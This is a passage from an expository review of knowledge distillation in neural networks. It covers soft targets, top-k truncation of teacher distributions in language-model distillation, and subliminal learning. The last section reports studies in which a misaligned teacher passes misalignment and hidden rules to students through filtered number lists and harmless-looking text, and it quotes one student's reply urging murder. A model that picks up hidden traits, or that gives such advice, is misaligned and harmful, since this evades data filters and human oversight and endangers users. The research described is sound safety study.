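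*Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (Adelöw, Gamba and Maki, 2025) makes a broader comparison, across ten combinations of network and data set. Distillation from an ensemble of three models beat label smoothing in nine of them, but by very different margins. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, label smoothing raised accuracy by 1.08 points and distillation by 1.33. For a 101-layer network on the smaller TinyImageNet, label smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.38 points, while distillation raised it by 1.94. An ensemble also gives better top answers than a single model, so the probabilities on wrong answers can't account for the whole margin.

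Some theory supports the regularisation account. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) cites a proof that, in kernel ridge regression, a simple statistical model, training a model on its own predictions is equivalent to a stronger penalty on complexity. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that the effect differs between examples. On some, soft targets made the student's predictions more stable but less accurate on average. Distillation helped less at temperatures where there were more of these examples.

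### Soft targets as estimates of the true probabilities

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gives a different account, in which a teacher's probabilities on wrong answers are useful because they approximate the true class probabilities. An input can have more than one possible label. A hard target records a single draw from the true probabilities, whereas a perfect teacher would supply the probabilities themselves.

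Suppose the first model's probabilities match the true frequencies after the bleach prompt. The model's loss on a hard-target example still averages 0.431, but the standard deviation is about 1.0, so an average over 100 examples would typically be off by about 0.1. With the true probabilities as a soft target, the loss is exactly 0.431 on every example. Menon and colleagues prove that the average loss is never more variable with true probabilities as targets than with hard targets. A student that minimises a steadier estimate of its expected loss should do better on new data, especially when it has few training examples.

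Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. For these teachers, Menon and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected squared error in the student's training objective. One part of the limit is the variance of the soft loss divided by the number of examples, and the other grows with the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. More examples shrink only the first part, so a good teacher needs probabilities close to the true ones, not just a top answer that is usually right.

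They checked this on artificial data by distorting a teacher's probabilities without changing its top answers. Student accuracy was highest with the undistorted teacher and fell as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-100, they trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers chose the right answer more often, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less accurate, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. On this account, a moderate temperature helps because it corrects overconfident probabilities. In one test, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and the student did best at 3.

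Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that more accurate teachers often produce worse students, but attributed this to the student's limited capacity. On ImageNet, an 18-layer student had an error rate of 30.24% without a teacher, and 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95% with three successively more accurate teachers. On CIFAR-10, small students' predictions differed from their teachers' more often as the teachers got wider. Menon and colleagues saw the same general trends with 14- and 20-layer students, which suggests that capacity is not the whole explanation. Cho and Hariharan's remedy, stopping the teacher's training early, fits both explanations, because an early-stopped teacher should be both easier to copy and less overconfident.

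The statistical account is incomplete. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that it does not explain why a lower expected loss should mean more correct top answers, though it adds that later work supplies a justification. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, accepts the lower-variance argument as an explanation of what soft labels do but finds that it does not fully explain how a student uses them.

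This explanation also fits the MNIST results poorly. Menon and colleagues show that the advantage in variance disappears when every input has only one possible label, and almost every MNIST digit has only one. At a temperature of 20, the target for a clear 2 can give 3 half the probability of 2, though people would label it a 3 far less often than that. The probabilities that taught the student about 3s seem to have measured visual resemblance, with values far from the true label frequencies.

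### Students that do not match their teachers

All these accounts assume that the student learns the teacher's distribution. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the student matches it. Their measures included agreement, the share of images on which teacher and student have the same top answer, and KL divergence, which also accounts for the probabilities on wrong answers.

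A small student network trained on MNIST with plenty of extra images agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. A 56-layer student on CIFAR-100 agreed with its teacher on less than 80%, although it had the same design and could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. For five-model ensembles, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. Much of this agreement was incidental. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, presumably because all of them were often right.

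On CIFAR-100 test images, the KL divergence between a 20-layer student and its identically built teacher averaged 0.84 nats, compared with only 0.137 nats for swapping "ice" and "vinegar" in the bleach example.

Stanton and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between student and teacher to optimisation. The 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The student reached nearly full agreement when the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the blend, but settled on a different and worse solution when they made up 25% or less.

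When teacher and student had the same design, closer copying even lowered the student's accuracy. This makes sense, because a perfect copy makes all its teacher's mistakes, so a student can beat its teacher only by differing from it. When the teacher was an ensemble much better than the student, closer copying tended to help. The students closest to an ensemble were also always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it only indirectly measures whether the student learned the rest of the teacher's distribution.

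Newer results differ by setting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small image data sets, students that agreed more with their teachers improved more, though none agreed fully. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance.

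In an extreme case, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Dark Knowledge*) trained students on blends of two images, although the teacher had never been trained on blends. By their measure, the teacher's outputs on these blends mostly reflected confusion about unfamiliar input rather than relations between classes. The students still became more accurate and much less overconfident. A gain from distillation is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's wrong answers were informative.

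### Class averages and single examples

If the probabilities on wrong answers do hold information, some of it might be common to any model trained on the same data. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared 152-layer teachers on CIFAR-100 with 18-layer baseline models that had no teacher. For each class, they averaged the teacher's probabilities over all test images and compared them with the baseline's mistakes, such as how often it labelled a beaver an otter. With the correct class left out, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.85 and a cosine similarity of 0.76, where a cosine similarity of 1 would mean the same proportions.

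The overlap in actual amounts was much lower. Kang and Kim compared the numbers in pairs and divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. Identical patterns would score 1, and the average was 0.38. The two bleach models would score 0.29 on their wrong answers. Part of the shortfall may come from scale, since the score also drops when one model's error rate exceeds the total probability the other gives to wrong answers. Still, a small model's own errors evidently show roughly which classes resemble each other, but not the teacher's specific numbers.

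Kang and Kim then used the outline for training. Their method turns a model's own table of confusions into soft targets, with the same target for every image in a class. With 200 passes through the data, it raised the 18-layer network's accuracy from 75.86% to 76.85%. Two deeper networks gained 0.26 and 0.15 points, and a fourth network lost 0.32. Longer training gave better results, but the baselines were not trained longer. Relying on the confusions for too long lowered accuracy, which Kang and Kim attribute to the model reinforcing bad associations, such as one between birds and cars.

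Kang and Kim also examined the students' features, which are recurring patterns of activity in the layer before the output. Baseline models used about 71 features per image, distilled students 60 and teachers 59. Students shared 170 features with teachers, while baselines shared 96. Kang and Kim interpret this as regularisation that removes features useful for only a few images. Softness and similarity may therefore not be fully separate explanations, since both could steer the student towards features that many images share.

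Class averages leave out whatever is particular to one image. Adelöw and colleagues make the division explicit by writing a model's output for an image as

output = average output for the image's class + deviation for this image

The two handwritten 2s show the difference. If half of all 2s had a probability of one in a million for "3" and one in a billion for "7", and the other half had the reverse, the class average would be the same for "3" and "7". Only each image's deviation from that average would show which digit it resembles more. The student that had never seen a 3 probably depended on such deviations, because a class average could have shown it only that, for example, 8s are generally somewhat like 3s.

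The deviations are also easier to lose. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, Adelöw and colleagues found that the deviations shrank towards zero, to varying degrees, under earlier methods that train a model on its own predictions and keep the hard targets in the loss. They attribute this to neural collapse. Their own method, which starts from the labels but then updates each image's target using only the model's successive predictions, preserved the deviations. It also improved accuracy in most tests and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet from 20–30% to about 1–2% for two types of network. This does not prove that the deviations caused the improvement, because when they changed an older method into theirs one step at a time, the gain in accuracy came from a different loss function.

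### A comparison with human judgement

All of these studies judge a model's probabilities by their effect on other models. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to check them against human answers instead. Its data set, CIFAR-10H, contains labels from many people for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog, those shares are the image's soft target.

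Peterson and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the usual way, on hard targets, did not show human-like uncertainty. Training on the human distributions gave them that uncertainty and made them better at handling images unlike those in the training set. The human distributions therefore contained useful information that training on hard targets had not produced, so a model's soft outputs can't substitute for them.

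Models and people partly agree on which images are hard. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used human labels to calculate an uncertainty score for each image. More accurate classifiers made a larger share of their errors on images that people found uncertain. But over 80% of the images scored below 0.1, meaning that nearly everyone gave the same answer, so for those images the human labels provide little evidence about whether a model ranks the other nine classes correctly. Adelöw and colleagues' class averages link various animals with one another, as a person might, but also link birds with airplanes, perhaps because both tend to appear against the sky.

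The best-supported claim is that wrong-answer probabilities can contain detailed information about resemblance, since nothing else explains how a student could recognise a digit missing from its training images. The evidence that this information is the main reason distillation works is much weaker, because distillation with scrambled probabilities kept about 40% to 80% of the gain. Resemblance is also different from plausibility or harmlessness. On the bleach prompt, a model might rank "vinegar" above "gravel" because vinegar is a household liquid used for cleaning, and a student could learn that association without any indication that the mixture is poisonous.

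## What is lost when only the top answers are passed on

An image classifier with 10 or 100 classes can easily pass its whole distribution to a student, but a current language model would have to pass on 128,000 or more probabilities for every token of training text. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing these probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3 as the teacher. Running the teacher alongside the student avoids the storage, but both models must then fit in memory and the teacher has to recompute its distribution at every step (*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, 2026).

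Most developers therefore use top-k truncation. They keep the teacher's k most probable tokens at each position, with k typically between 10 and 128, and discard the rest. The discarded tokens form the tail, and their total probability, the tail mass, is usually small. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, an open model, the top 15 of 151,936 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions.

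The retained probabilities no longer sum to one, so the usual method renormalises them by dividing each by their total. With k = 2 in the bleach example, 0.90 for "water" and 0.06 for "ice" become 0.9375 and 0.0625. The method rescales the student's probabilities for the same two tokens in the same way, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions.

### Why the loss does not depend on tail mass

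*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that renormalising does not account for the missing probability, at least when the teacher alone determines which tokens to keep, although developers have often assumed that it does. After rescaling, the student's probabilities are a softmax over the retained logits alone, so adding the same constant to all of these logits leaves the loss unchanged, even though it shifts probability between the retained tokens and the tail. For example, if only "water" and "ice" are retained and the teacher's ratio between them is 15 to 1, a student that gives them 0.45 and 0.03 has a truncated loss of zero, even if it gives "vinegar" 0.50.

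Khanbayov and Kurban work through a case with twelve tokens, four of them retained. The teacher gives the four 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which leaves a tail mass of 0.20. One student matches the teacher exactly. A second student is the same except that its four retained logits are lower by ln 6, which divides their exponentials by six. The retained tokens' share shrinks from 0.80 to 0.133 while the tail's stays at 0.20, so after normalising, the tail holds 0.20/0.333 = 0.60. Each retained token now has half the probability the teacher gives it, but the ratios are unchanged and the truncated loss is still zero. The true divergence is

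0.80 × ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.60) = 0.335 nats

An identity in Ghita and Desai's appendix shows where this divergence comes from. If M is the total probability the teacher gives the retained tokens, then

full KL = M × (KL within the retained tokens) + (1 − M) × (KL within the tail) + (KL between the two models' totals)

The renormalised loss contains only the KL within the retained tokens. In the twelve-token case, the entire 0.335 comes from the last term.

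Training can still change the tail mass as a side effect. Suppose a student's two retained tokens have exponentiated logits of 8 and 2, and those of the tail tokens sum to 1, so the tail mass is 1/11 = 0.09. If the teacher gives the two retained tokens equal probability, training lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount until both exponentials are 4. The tail mass is then 1/9 = 0.11, and nothing in the loss reverses this increase. If the teacher were more confident than the student, training would lower the tail mass instead.

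The theorem covers a single position, but a real model uses the same parameters at every position. The directions in which the loss has no gradient differ between positions, and with 64 retained tokens and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, no common direction remains after about 33 positions. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore rely on a second result, that the full gradient equals the truncated gradient plus a term for the tails. This result still holds when summed over a whole text, and truncated training never computes the tail term.

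### How far the tail drifts

To see whether this matters in practice, Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama-3.1-8B into a one-billion-parameter student, keeping 256 tokens, and compared the result with distillation on the full vocabulary. They ran 500 training steps with six random seeds.

| Training loss | Student's tail mass at the start | Top-256 student at the end | Full-vocabulary student at the end |
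|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.0496 | 0.0784 | 0.0471 |
| Distillation plus cross-entropy | 0.0496 | 0.0542 | 0.0468 |

The teacher's tail mass was 0.0216. With distillation alone, the top-256 student's tail mass moved away from this value and was still doing so at the end, while the full-vocabulary student's moved slightly towards it. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss, as many recipes do, cut the gap between the students to about a quarter. Most of the extra probability went to common word beginnings such as "re", "pre" and "un", which often fall just outside the top 256.

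Khanbayov and Kurban consider the effect of keeping only the top tokens modest when the student trains on existing text. Changing the teacher–student pair changed the final divergence by a factor of 1.9, while raising k, the number of tokens kept, from 64 to 1,024 changed it by a factor of only 1.13. The effect was much larger in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. At positions where the teacher was relatively unsure, the divergence was 4.03 nats with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary. At the other positions, it was 0.45 with the top 100 and 0.42 with the full vocabulary.

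Averages like these can miss an error on a single important token. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a student, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, using two teachers, one for requests that need a tool call (a structured command to other software) and one for requests that need a direct reply. The reply teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability, but the token that opens a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of 500 prompts. Training on the reply teacher's list therefore did not correct the student's excess probability on this token, and the student called tools on 14.2% of the requests that needed none.

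Restoring the missing token to the reply teacher's list at every position cut this to 3.7%, while adding an unrelated token with a similar teacher probability changed it by about one percentage point. Restoring the missing token at the first position alone barely helped, because the student made its tool calls later in the reply. Restoring it at every position also made the student miss more of the calls it should have made. It made 79.1% of them, down from 91.5%.

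The same could happen with a harmful token. A good teacher gives "vinegar" little probability, so a short list of its top tokens leaves it out, and the loss then cannot correct a student that gives it high probability.

### When truncation is harmless or helpful

Ghita and Desai found no loss of benchmark performance even with very short lists. They distilled Qwen3-4B into a student with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions across many subjects. The student scored 47.7% when trained on the teacher's top 15 tokens and 47.4% when trained on the full vocabulary. However, it diverged more from the teacher's full distribution with the shortest lists. The test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so it could easily have missed a heavier tail.

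With the shortest lists, early runs often failed to produce the token that ends the model's reasoning, so Ghita and Desai always kept that token and the one that opens the reasoning. In a second model family, Nemotron, students trained on lists of 13 or 26 tokens never closed their reasoning and could not be scored, although 131 tokens were enough.

Truncation can improve the text a student generates. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) distilled a small model trained on TinyStories into students of the same size, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade 200 story continuations from 1 to 5. The student trained on targets truncated to five tokens scored 2.06, compared with 1.92 for the full-vocabulary student and 2.01 for the teacher. It had the lowest median loss but the highest mean loss, because it did much worse on rare tokens.

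Guo and colleagues, however, renormalised only the teacher. The student's probabilities still cover the whole vocabulary, but the target for every discarded token is zero, so training pushes the entire tail down. On the bleach prompt, "vinegar" would lose probability along with the harmless "sand" and "gravel". Anshumann and colleagues show that training also pushes the tail down if the teacher's retained probabilities are left unscaled, and that this makes students overconfident. In their tests, students with 300 million parameters did worse when fewer than about 25 tokens were retained than when trained without distillation. With three tokens, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.6%, compared with 0.7% for full distillation.

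These results come from measuring different things, so they conflict less than they seem. Khanbayov and Kurban reproduced three kinds of training from the literature and found that the full divergence kept falling in all of them as k rose to 4,096, though the gains beyond 1,024 were under 1%. With two Qwen3 teachers, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens even predicted new text slightly better than students trained on the full vocabulary. Why truncation helps in some settings remains unexplained. Khanbayov and Kurban had predicted that it would do less damage where the teacher ranks its tail tokens less consistently, but their experiments refuted this.

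### How many probabilities determine the rest

The discarded probabilities are sometimes recoverable. The teacher computes all its logits from the d numbers in its hidden state, and anyone who knows the unembedding matrix can treat those numbers as unknowns in a system of linear equations. The ratio of two retained probabilities gives the difference between their logits, and so provides one equation. A list of k tokens provides k − 1 equations, so it takes at least d + 1 tokens to determine the hidden state and, from it, every other probability at that position.

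Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, x and y, and the rows were "water" (1, 0), "ice" (0, 1), "sand" (0, 0.558), "gravel" (0.212, 0) and "vinegar" (0, 0). If "water" is 15 times as probable as "ice", then x − y = ln 15 = 2.71. Both x = 5.19, y = 2.48 and x = 3.71, y = 1 satisfy this equation, but the first pair gives "vinegar" a probability of 0.005 and the second gives it 0.021. If "sand" is a third as probable as "ice", then 0.442y = ln 3, which only the first pair satisfies. The probabilities of "water", "ice" and "sand" are therefore enough to calculate the probability of "vinegar".

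Reconstructing a teacher's full distribution from the probabilities of only some tokens relies on the same restriction as the softmax bottleneck. Earlier researchers had used the same algebra to extract output layers from commercial models. Khanbayov and Kurban tested the reconstruction on seven open teachers with hidden sizes (d) from 2,048 to 8,192. With d + 1 tokens, it was exact up to rounding error for all seven. With 256 tokens, the best guess for Qwen3-1.7B was still 0.485 nats from the true distribution. The truncated lists they found in published work were 14 to 500 times too short for exact reconstruction.

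A list below the threshold doesn't determine the teacher's distribution at any single position. But a student trains on millions of positions and may learn more about the teacher from all of them together, so the threshold doesn't set a limit on what distillation can teach.

### Ways to restore the tail

Some proposed fixes give the student model a target for the total probability of the tokens left out, some for how that probability is divided among those tokens, and some for both.

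| Training target | Target for total tail mass | Target for its division |
|---|---|---|
| Top k, both models renormalised | none | none |
| Top k, only the teacher renormalised | zero | none |
| Top k plus one bucket | teacher's value | none |
| Random sample of tokens | teacher's value, on average | teacher's values, on average |
| Teacher's hidden state | teacher's value | teacher's values |

The simplest fix is to add one bucket that holds all the remaining probability. In Anshumann and colleagues' tests with 50 tokens, the bucket nearly eliminated the student's overconfidence and lowered its loss from 2.80 to 2.77, compared with 2.75 for full distillation. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a released model family trained with a closely related loss, which separately matches the total probability of the top tokens and the ratios among them.

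The bucket records only the total probability of the tokens in it, so a student can match that total but divide it differently from the teacher. On the bleach prompt with k = 2, the bucket would hold 0.04. A student that gave "vinegar" 0.038 and "sand" and "gravel" 0.001 each would have a bucket loss of zero, even though it would be over seven times as likely as the teacher to recommend vinegar. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that merging tokens can only lower a KL divergence, so a small bucket loss does not guarantee a small divergence over the full distribution. It does limit how much the two models' tail masses can differ, and by a standard inequality, a bucket loss of 0.0002 nats means they differ by at most 0.01.

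The bucket matters most in on-policy distillation, where growth in the student's tail can lead to more growth. A student with a heavier tail writes more tokens outside the teacher's list, which leads to text where the teacher is unsure. In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on mathematics problems, using a list of 16 tokens. Under the renormalised loss, the student's tail mass rose to about 0.6. With a bucket, it stayed near zero, and accuracy on MATH500 was 77.9% instead of 68.8%. The bucket raised a Llama student's accuracy from 31.3% to 50.8%, but a smaller Qwen3 student gained less than two points. The benefit is smaller when the list is longer or the student starts out closer to the teacher.

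This loss still omits the student's tail mass times the KL divergence within the tail. Huang and Wei also derived a correction that uses the token the student generated and recovers the full divergence on average, but it improved average accuracy by less than a point because the tail mass was near zero, leaving little to correct. Using a toy model, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) found in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the effect of a bucket also depends on which model picks the top tokens. Early in training, lowering k made the student's distribution more spread out with a bucket if the student picked the tokens, but with renormalising if the teacher did.

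Anshumann and colleagues prefer to draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens sometimes appear in the target and the target is correct on average. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, their student matched full distillation. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 models use a similar approach with 256 sampled tokens.

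Storing the teacher's hidden state preserves all the logits, because they can be computed from it. For Qwen3-8B this takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for the full set of logits and 1,536 for the top 256. DeepSeek already uses this method. In Khanbayov and Kurban's Llama experiment, students trained from stored hidden states reached a perplexity of 11.656 on new text, almost the same as with the teacher running live (11.653) and better than with the top 256 tokens (12.150).

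The method requires access to the teacher's internals, which commercial interfaces don't normally provide. It also copies the teacher's tail indiscriminately, and Khanbayov and Kurban warn that this does harm if the tail encodes harmful content.

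## Traits that pass between models through unrelated outputs

A teacher model can pass on an unwanted trait even if nothing in its outputs is harmful. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can pick up traits unrelated to the text it trains on. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In its best-known experiment, a teacher that favoured owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to favour owls too.

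### Owls in lists of numbers

The researchers start with two copies of the same base model. They give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it to love owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards any reply that isn't a plain list in the required format. The researchers fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists without giving it the owl instruction. They then ask the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

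A student model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. The control is needed because training on any lists of numbers might change a model's preferences. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. It chose cats in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers and 91.1% after training on a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

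Cloud and colleagues also tested a more serious trait, using a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code. A student trained on the teacher's number lists still became misaligned, giving harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after they removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The same happened to students trained on the teacher's worked solutions to maths problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless ones. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student gave the reply that Live Science used as a headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Such answers are not typical, and Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, describe the misalignment transferred in this line of work as diffuse and modest in size.

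One possible explanation is that the filters missed clues to the model's preference. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a co-author of the study, gives two possible examples in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*. The owl-loving model often wrote 121, the plate number of the snowy owl in *Birds of America*, and the eagle-loving model wrote 747, which suggests a Boeing aircraft.

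Links like these can't explain most of the effect. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, though other capable models should also learn from the lists if they carried a meaning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers in the replies also destroys the signal, even though a telltale number would survive shuffling.

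### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times with different random seeds. Their network passes an MNIST image through two hidden layers of 256 units and produces 13 logits, one for each of the ten digits and three auxiliary logits that have no assigned meaning.

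Teacher and student start with identical random weights. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits, using cross-entropy over the ten digit logits alone. Its auxiliary logits also change, because the network computes them from the same hidden layers. The student then trains on 60,000 images of random noise. For each image, a softmax turns each network's three auxiliary logits into probabilities, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

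The student's training includes no digits, labels or digit logits from the teacher. When Kitkana and Arora tested it on real digits, using its logits for the ten digits, it was right 55% of the time on average, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. This result is stranger than that of the student that recognised 3s without having seen one, because that student received the teacher's probabilities for "3".

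Li and colleagues used a similar network to find out which conditions matter.

| Student | Accuracy on real digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Different initial weights | 9.52 |
| Same initial weights, only the auxiliary output rows trained | 8.37 |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layers trained | 73.11 |
| No training | 8.37 |

The knowledge evidently passes through the hidden layers. Matching the auxiliary logits changes these layers roughly as learning digits changed the teacher's. The student's digit rows still have the initial values they shared with the teacher's, so they still work with the changed layers. Li and colleagues also found that the student learned more from random noise than from real digit images. They attribute this to noise activating more of the network, so that the auxiliary logits reflect more of what the teacher learned.

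### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for the case where the student and teacher start from the same weights and the teacher has taken one small training step. If the student then takes a small enough gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction.

The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jδ. Gradient descent with step size η then changes the student's weights by

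η JᵀJδ

The dot product of this change with δ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher's step went in the direction that lowered its loss on digits, so a student step partly in that direction lowers the same loss.

For example, suppose the teacher's training changed its two weights by 0.2 and −0.1, and the only auxiliary output is the sum of the weights. The teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's, so training the student to match it raises both of the student's weights equally. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two models' weight changes is still positive because it is proportional to 0.2 − 0.1.

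The argument requires shared starting weights because it uses the same J for both networks. If the student started from different weights, the gap between the outputs would mostly reflect that difference, and closing it would not particularly tend to teach the student about digits.

The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student acquires, so Kitkana and Arora tracked the student throughout training. On 78% of steps, its update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition, though the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.0075. This weak but persistent component was enough for the student to learn the digits. When they removed it wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before.

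The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher that differs only in its system prompt has the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The vector presumably affects both which animal the model prefers and, by accident, which numbers it writes, so a student that learns to imitate the numbers also acquires the preference.

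### Whether the signal lies in the unchosen tokens

The student copies the teacher's probabilities in the digit experiment, but in the owl experiment it trains on hard targets, the tokens the teacher sampled. It could still pick up dark knowledge, because thousands of samples show roughly how probable each number was. A stricter test gives the student only the teacher's most probable token at each position, which hides how probable the others were.

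In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) experimented on Pythia-410M by fine-tuning a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", and training a student on the teacher's next-token distribution over random prompts. The loss excluded "seven", so it didn't directly reward the student for predicting that token. Yet the student's probability of "seven" on neutral prompts rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

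Madl traces this to token entanglement, an overlap between rows of the unembedding matrix. The previous section used a hidden state of two numbers, x and y, with unembedding rows (0, 1) for "ice" and (0, 0.558) for "sand". Suppose a student must raise the logit of "sand" by 1, and "ice" doesn't appear in the loss. If the rows stay fixed, y must rise by 1.79, which also raises the logit of "ice" by 1.79. Because of the softmax bottleneck, many rows in a real model must overlap in this way. The closest neighbours of "seven" are words such as "six", "eight" and "nine", and a student that copies the teacher's raised probabilities for these words also raises "seven".

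Two interventions support this account. Madl changed the row for "seven" so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours' rows, and the probability of "seven" fell below 0.001. An equally large change in random directions had no effect. When Madl also left the 100 nearest neighbours out of the loss, the probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 other tokens of similar frequency had no effect.

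When Madl replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single top token, the average probability of the favoured token was 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the full distribution. The trait therefore depends on which token ranks first across many prompts, which hard targets preserve, and hardly at all on the small probabilities at each position. This is evidence against the simplest dark-knowledge reading, in which the relative probabilities of wrong answers carry the trait. However, the loss excludes the favoured token, so the "top" token that the student copies may often be the teacher's second choice. The test therefore rules out a role for the low-probability tokens more clearly than it rules out a role for the second choice.

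Results with lists of numbers are mixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's temperature. A preference for cats passed on most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, but a preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures, where less probable numbers appear more often. They suggest that the difference depends on how the teacher's probability is spread at the positions where its preference changes which number it writes. If one number has most of the probability, the top token would show the whole effect, but if several numbers have similar probabilities, only repeated sampling would.

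The unchosen tokens can be essential for passing on a complex skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The base model could not have learned this task from text on the internet. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, and a filter removed every digit and every word related to the task.

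A student trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained in the same way on sampled tokens learned to answer with four whole numbers but explained none of the variance. In this case, the useful information was in the probabilities of tokens other than the most probable one, and the top 32 were enough to pass some of it on.

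Sampled tokens did transfer a skill that the base model already had in part. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Sampled tokens may be enough to strengthen a skill the student already has in part, while a new skill needs more information per token. More text might partly make up for having less information per token. In another experiment, a teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French after a female name. The rule passed to a student through 90,000 number lists with the top 32 probabilities, and through 4.5 million lists with sampled tokens, though the two teachers also differed.

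### Disputes about the cause

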